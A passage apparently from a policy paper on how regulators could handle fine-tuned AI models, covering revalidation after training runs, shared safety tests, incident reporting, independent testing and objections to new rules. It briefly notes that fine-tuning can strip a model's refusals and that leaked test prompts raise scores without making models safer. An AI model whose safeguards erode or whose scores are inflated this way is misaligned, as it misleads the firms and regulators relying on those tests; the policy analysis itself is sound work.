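Regulators could require firms to revalidate a model after any fine-tuning. Firms would then not have to decide whether a training run was important enough to test, because they cannot judge this well without testing.

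Such a broad reading of "substantial modification" would add delay and work to each update. Schnurr opposes it because it could discourage firms from improving their systems. Updates that repair a model's refusals would face the same delay and extra work. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, could consider checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial one, though he notes that this would also be a burden.

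Regulators could require a firm to test the model after every training run, but to seek new approval only if the results fell outside limits set in advance. A periodic check against the original model would still help, since a model can pass each test and end up far from the original.

#### Shared safety tests

A bank can measure drift more easily if the developer of the starting model publishes its safety tests, because the bank can rerun them. Similarly, Henderson and colleagues want policymakers to encourage developers to share their safety tools, so that customers can restore safeguards after fine-tuning. They also want developers to warn customers that safeguards may not survive. The warning would take almost no effort and could prompt an executive to ask about refusals, but it would not show whether a particular model had lost any safeguards.

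The main objection to publishing tests is that they stop working once everyone has them. The prompts can end up in training data, which raises scores without making models safer, and attackers can look for requests that the tests omit. Developers could publish some prompts and hold back others, but then someone would have to run the unpublished ones for each customer. That is practical for a hosted service but harder for an open model with thousands of users.

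General tests would still miss much of what matters to a bank or hospital. Researchers have mostly argued for shared specialist test sets by building them, as with TRIDENT. If 200 firms split TRIDENT's $18,000 labelling bill, each would pay $90. Seth and colleagues' library lets firms keep the test procedure the same while they change the model, which makes results easier to compare.

However, a shared set of test prompts could lead a whole industry to miss the same failures. If every bank relied only on English prompts, they would all miss failures that occur only in Portuguese. Firms would need to add their own tests, and whoever maintained the shared set would have to keep replacing old prompts.

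#### Reports of incidents

Williams and colleagues list incident reporting as one of the duties lawmakers could place on modifiers. Reports would help regulators learn which side effects hurt people, which laboratory tests cannot show. Firms would have to investigate incidents, remove confidential details and accept some risk of legal action.

Reports would cover only what firms notice, so a bank that monitors its model carefully may report more incidents than one that doesn't. A regulator could also collect the results of tests that models failed before release, and promise not to punish firms for reporting them. Those results would show how often fine-tuning causes damage, including damage that firms fixed before release.

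#### Independent tests for the highest-risk uses

EU law already requires outside assessment of many medical devices, but it generally lets providers of credit-scoring systems and tools for judges assess their own products. The FDA's discussion paper proposes that the people who evaluate a medical device's answers be independent of its maker.

An independent tester has less reason to choose easy tests, and can keep its prompts secret. But outside testing adds fees and delays, and there are probably too few people who understand both the technology and the field. A firm that receives an official certificate may also stop looking for problems that the tester missed. Outside testing is easiest to justify where a mistake could injure a patient or decide a court case, and much harder to justify for every tool that drafts letters.

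### The case against new rules

The tests may be too immature to put into law. Guard models can mislabel a one-letter answer as harmful, and small samples can miss a serious decline. If a regulator required a pass mark on a single benchmark, it could block a harmless model and approve a dangerous one. The firm with the approved model might then cite its certificate when something went wrong. These problems are a strong argument against a compulsory pass mark, but a weaker one against requiring firms to run a comparison and keep the results, because firms that never run tests will not benefit from better ones.

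Small firms would bear a disproportionate burden. If a rule cost every firm $10,000 a year, a bank with a million customers would pay one cent per customer, while a law firm with ten lawyers would pay $1,000 per lawyer. Regulators would also struggle with the number of models. Williams and colleagues note that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosted over 900,000, many of them apparently modified versions of others. An exemption based only on a firm's size would be risky, because a tiny company can offer a chatbot to the whole public. Limiting the duty to models that the public can ask questions, or that help decide what happens to individuals, would be better.

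Opponents can also argue that existing liability is enough. A bank that harms customers may have to compensate them, so it already has a reason to test, and it knows its own product better than a regulator does. But liability works poorly when victims cannot trace the harm to fine-tuning. A lender that accepts a forged payslip is unlikely to learn which model helped to write it. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because the causal link is hard to prove. Such harm may also be rare, which would weaken the case for any new duty. Compulsory test records would make liability work better, because a court could see whether the bank had checked that the model still refused harmful requests, and what it found.

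Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU's AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus has mostly given the EU more time. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards meant to help firms comply, and by October 2026 they had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament.

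The delay leaves room for a modest change. Firms that follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The standards bodies could include a comparison of the model before and after fine-tuning in the standards they are still writing, which might avoid the need for new legislation. That would cover a fine-tuned credit-scoring model but not the hypothetical bank's assistant. For the assistant, a financial regulator could recommend the same comparison in its guidance.
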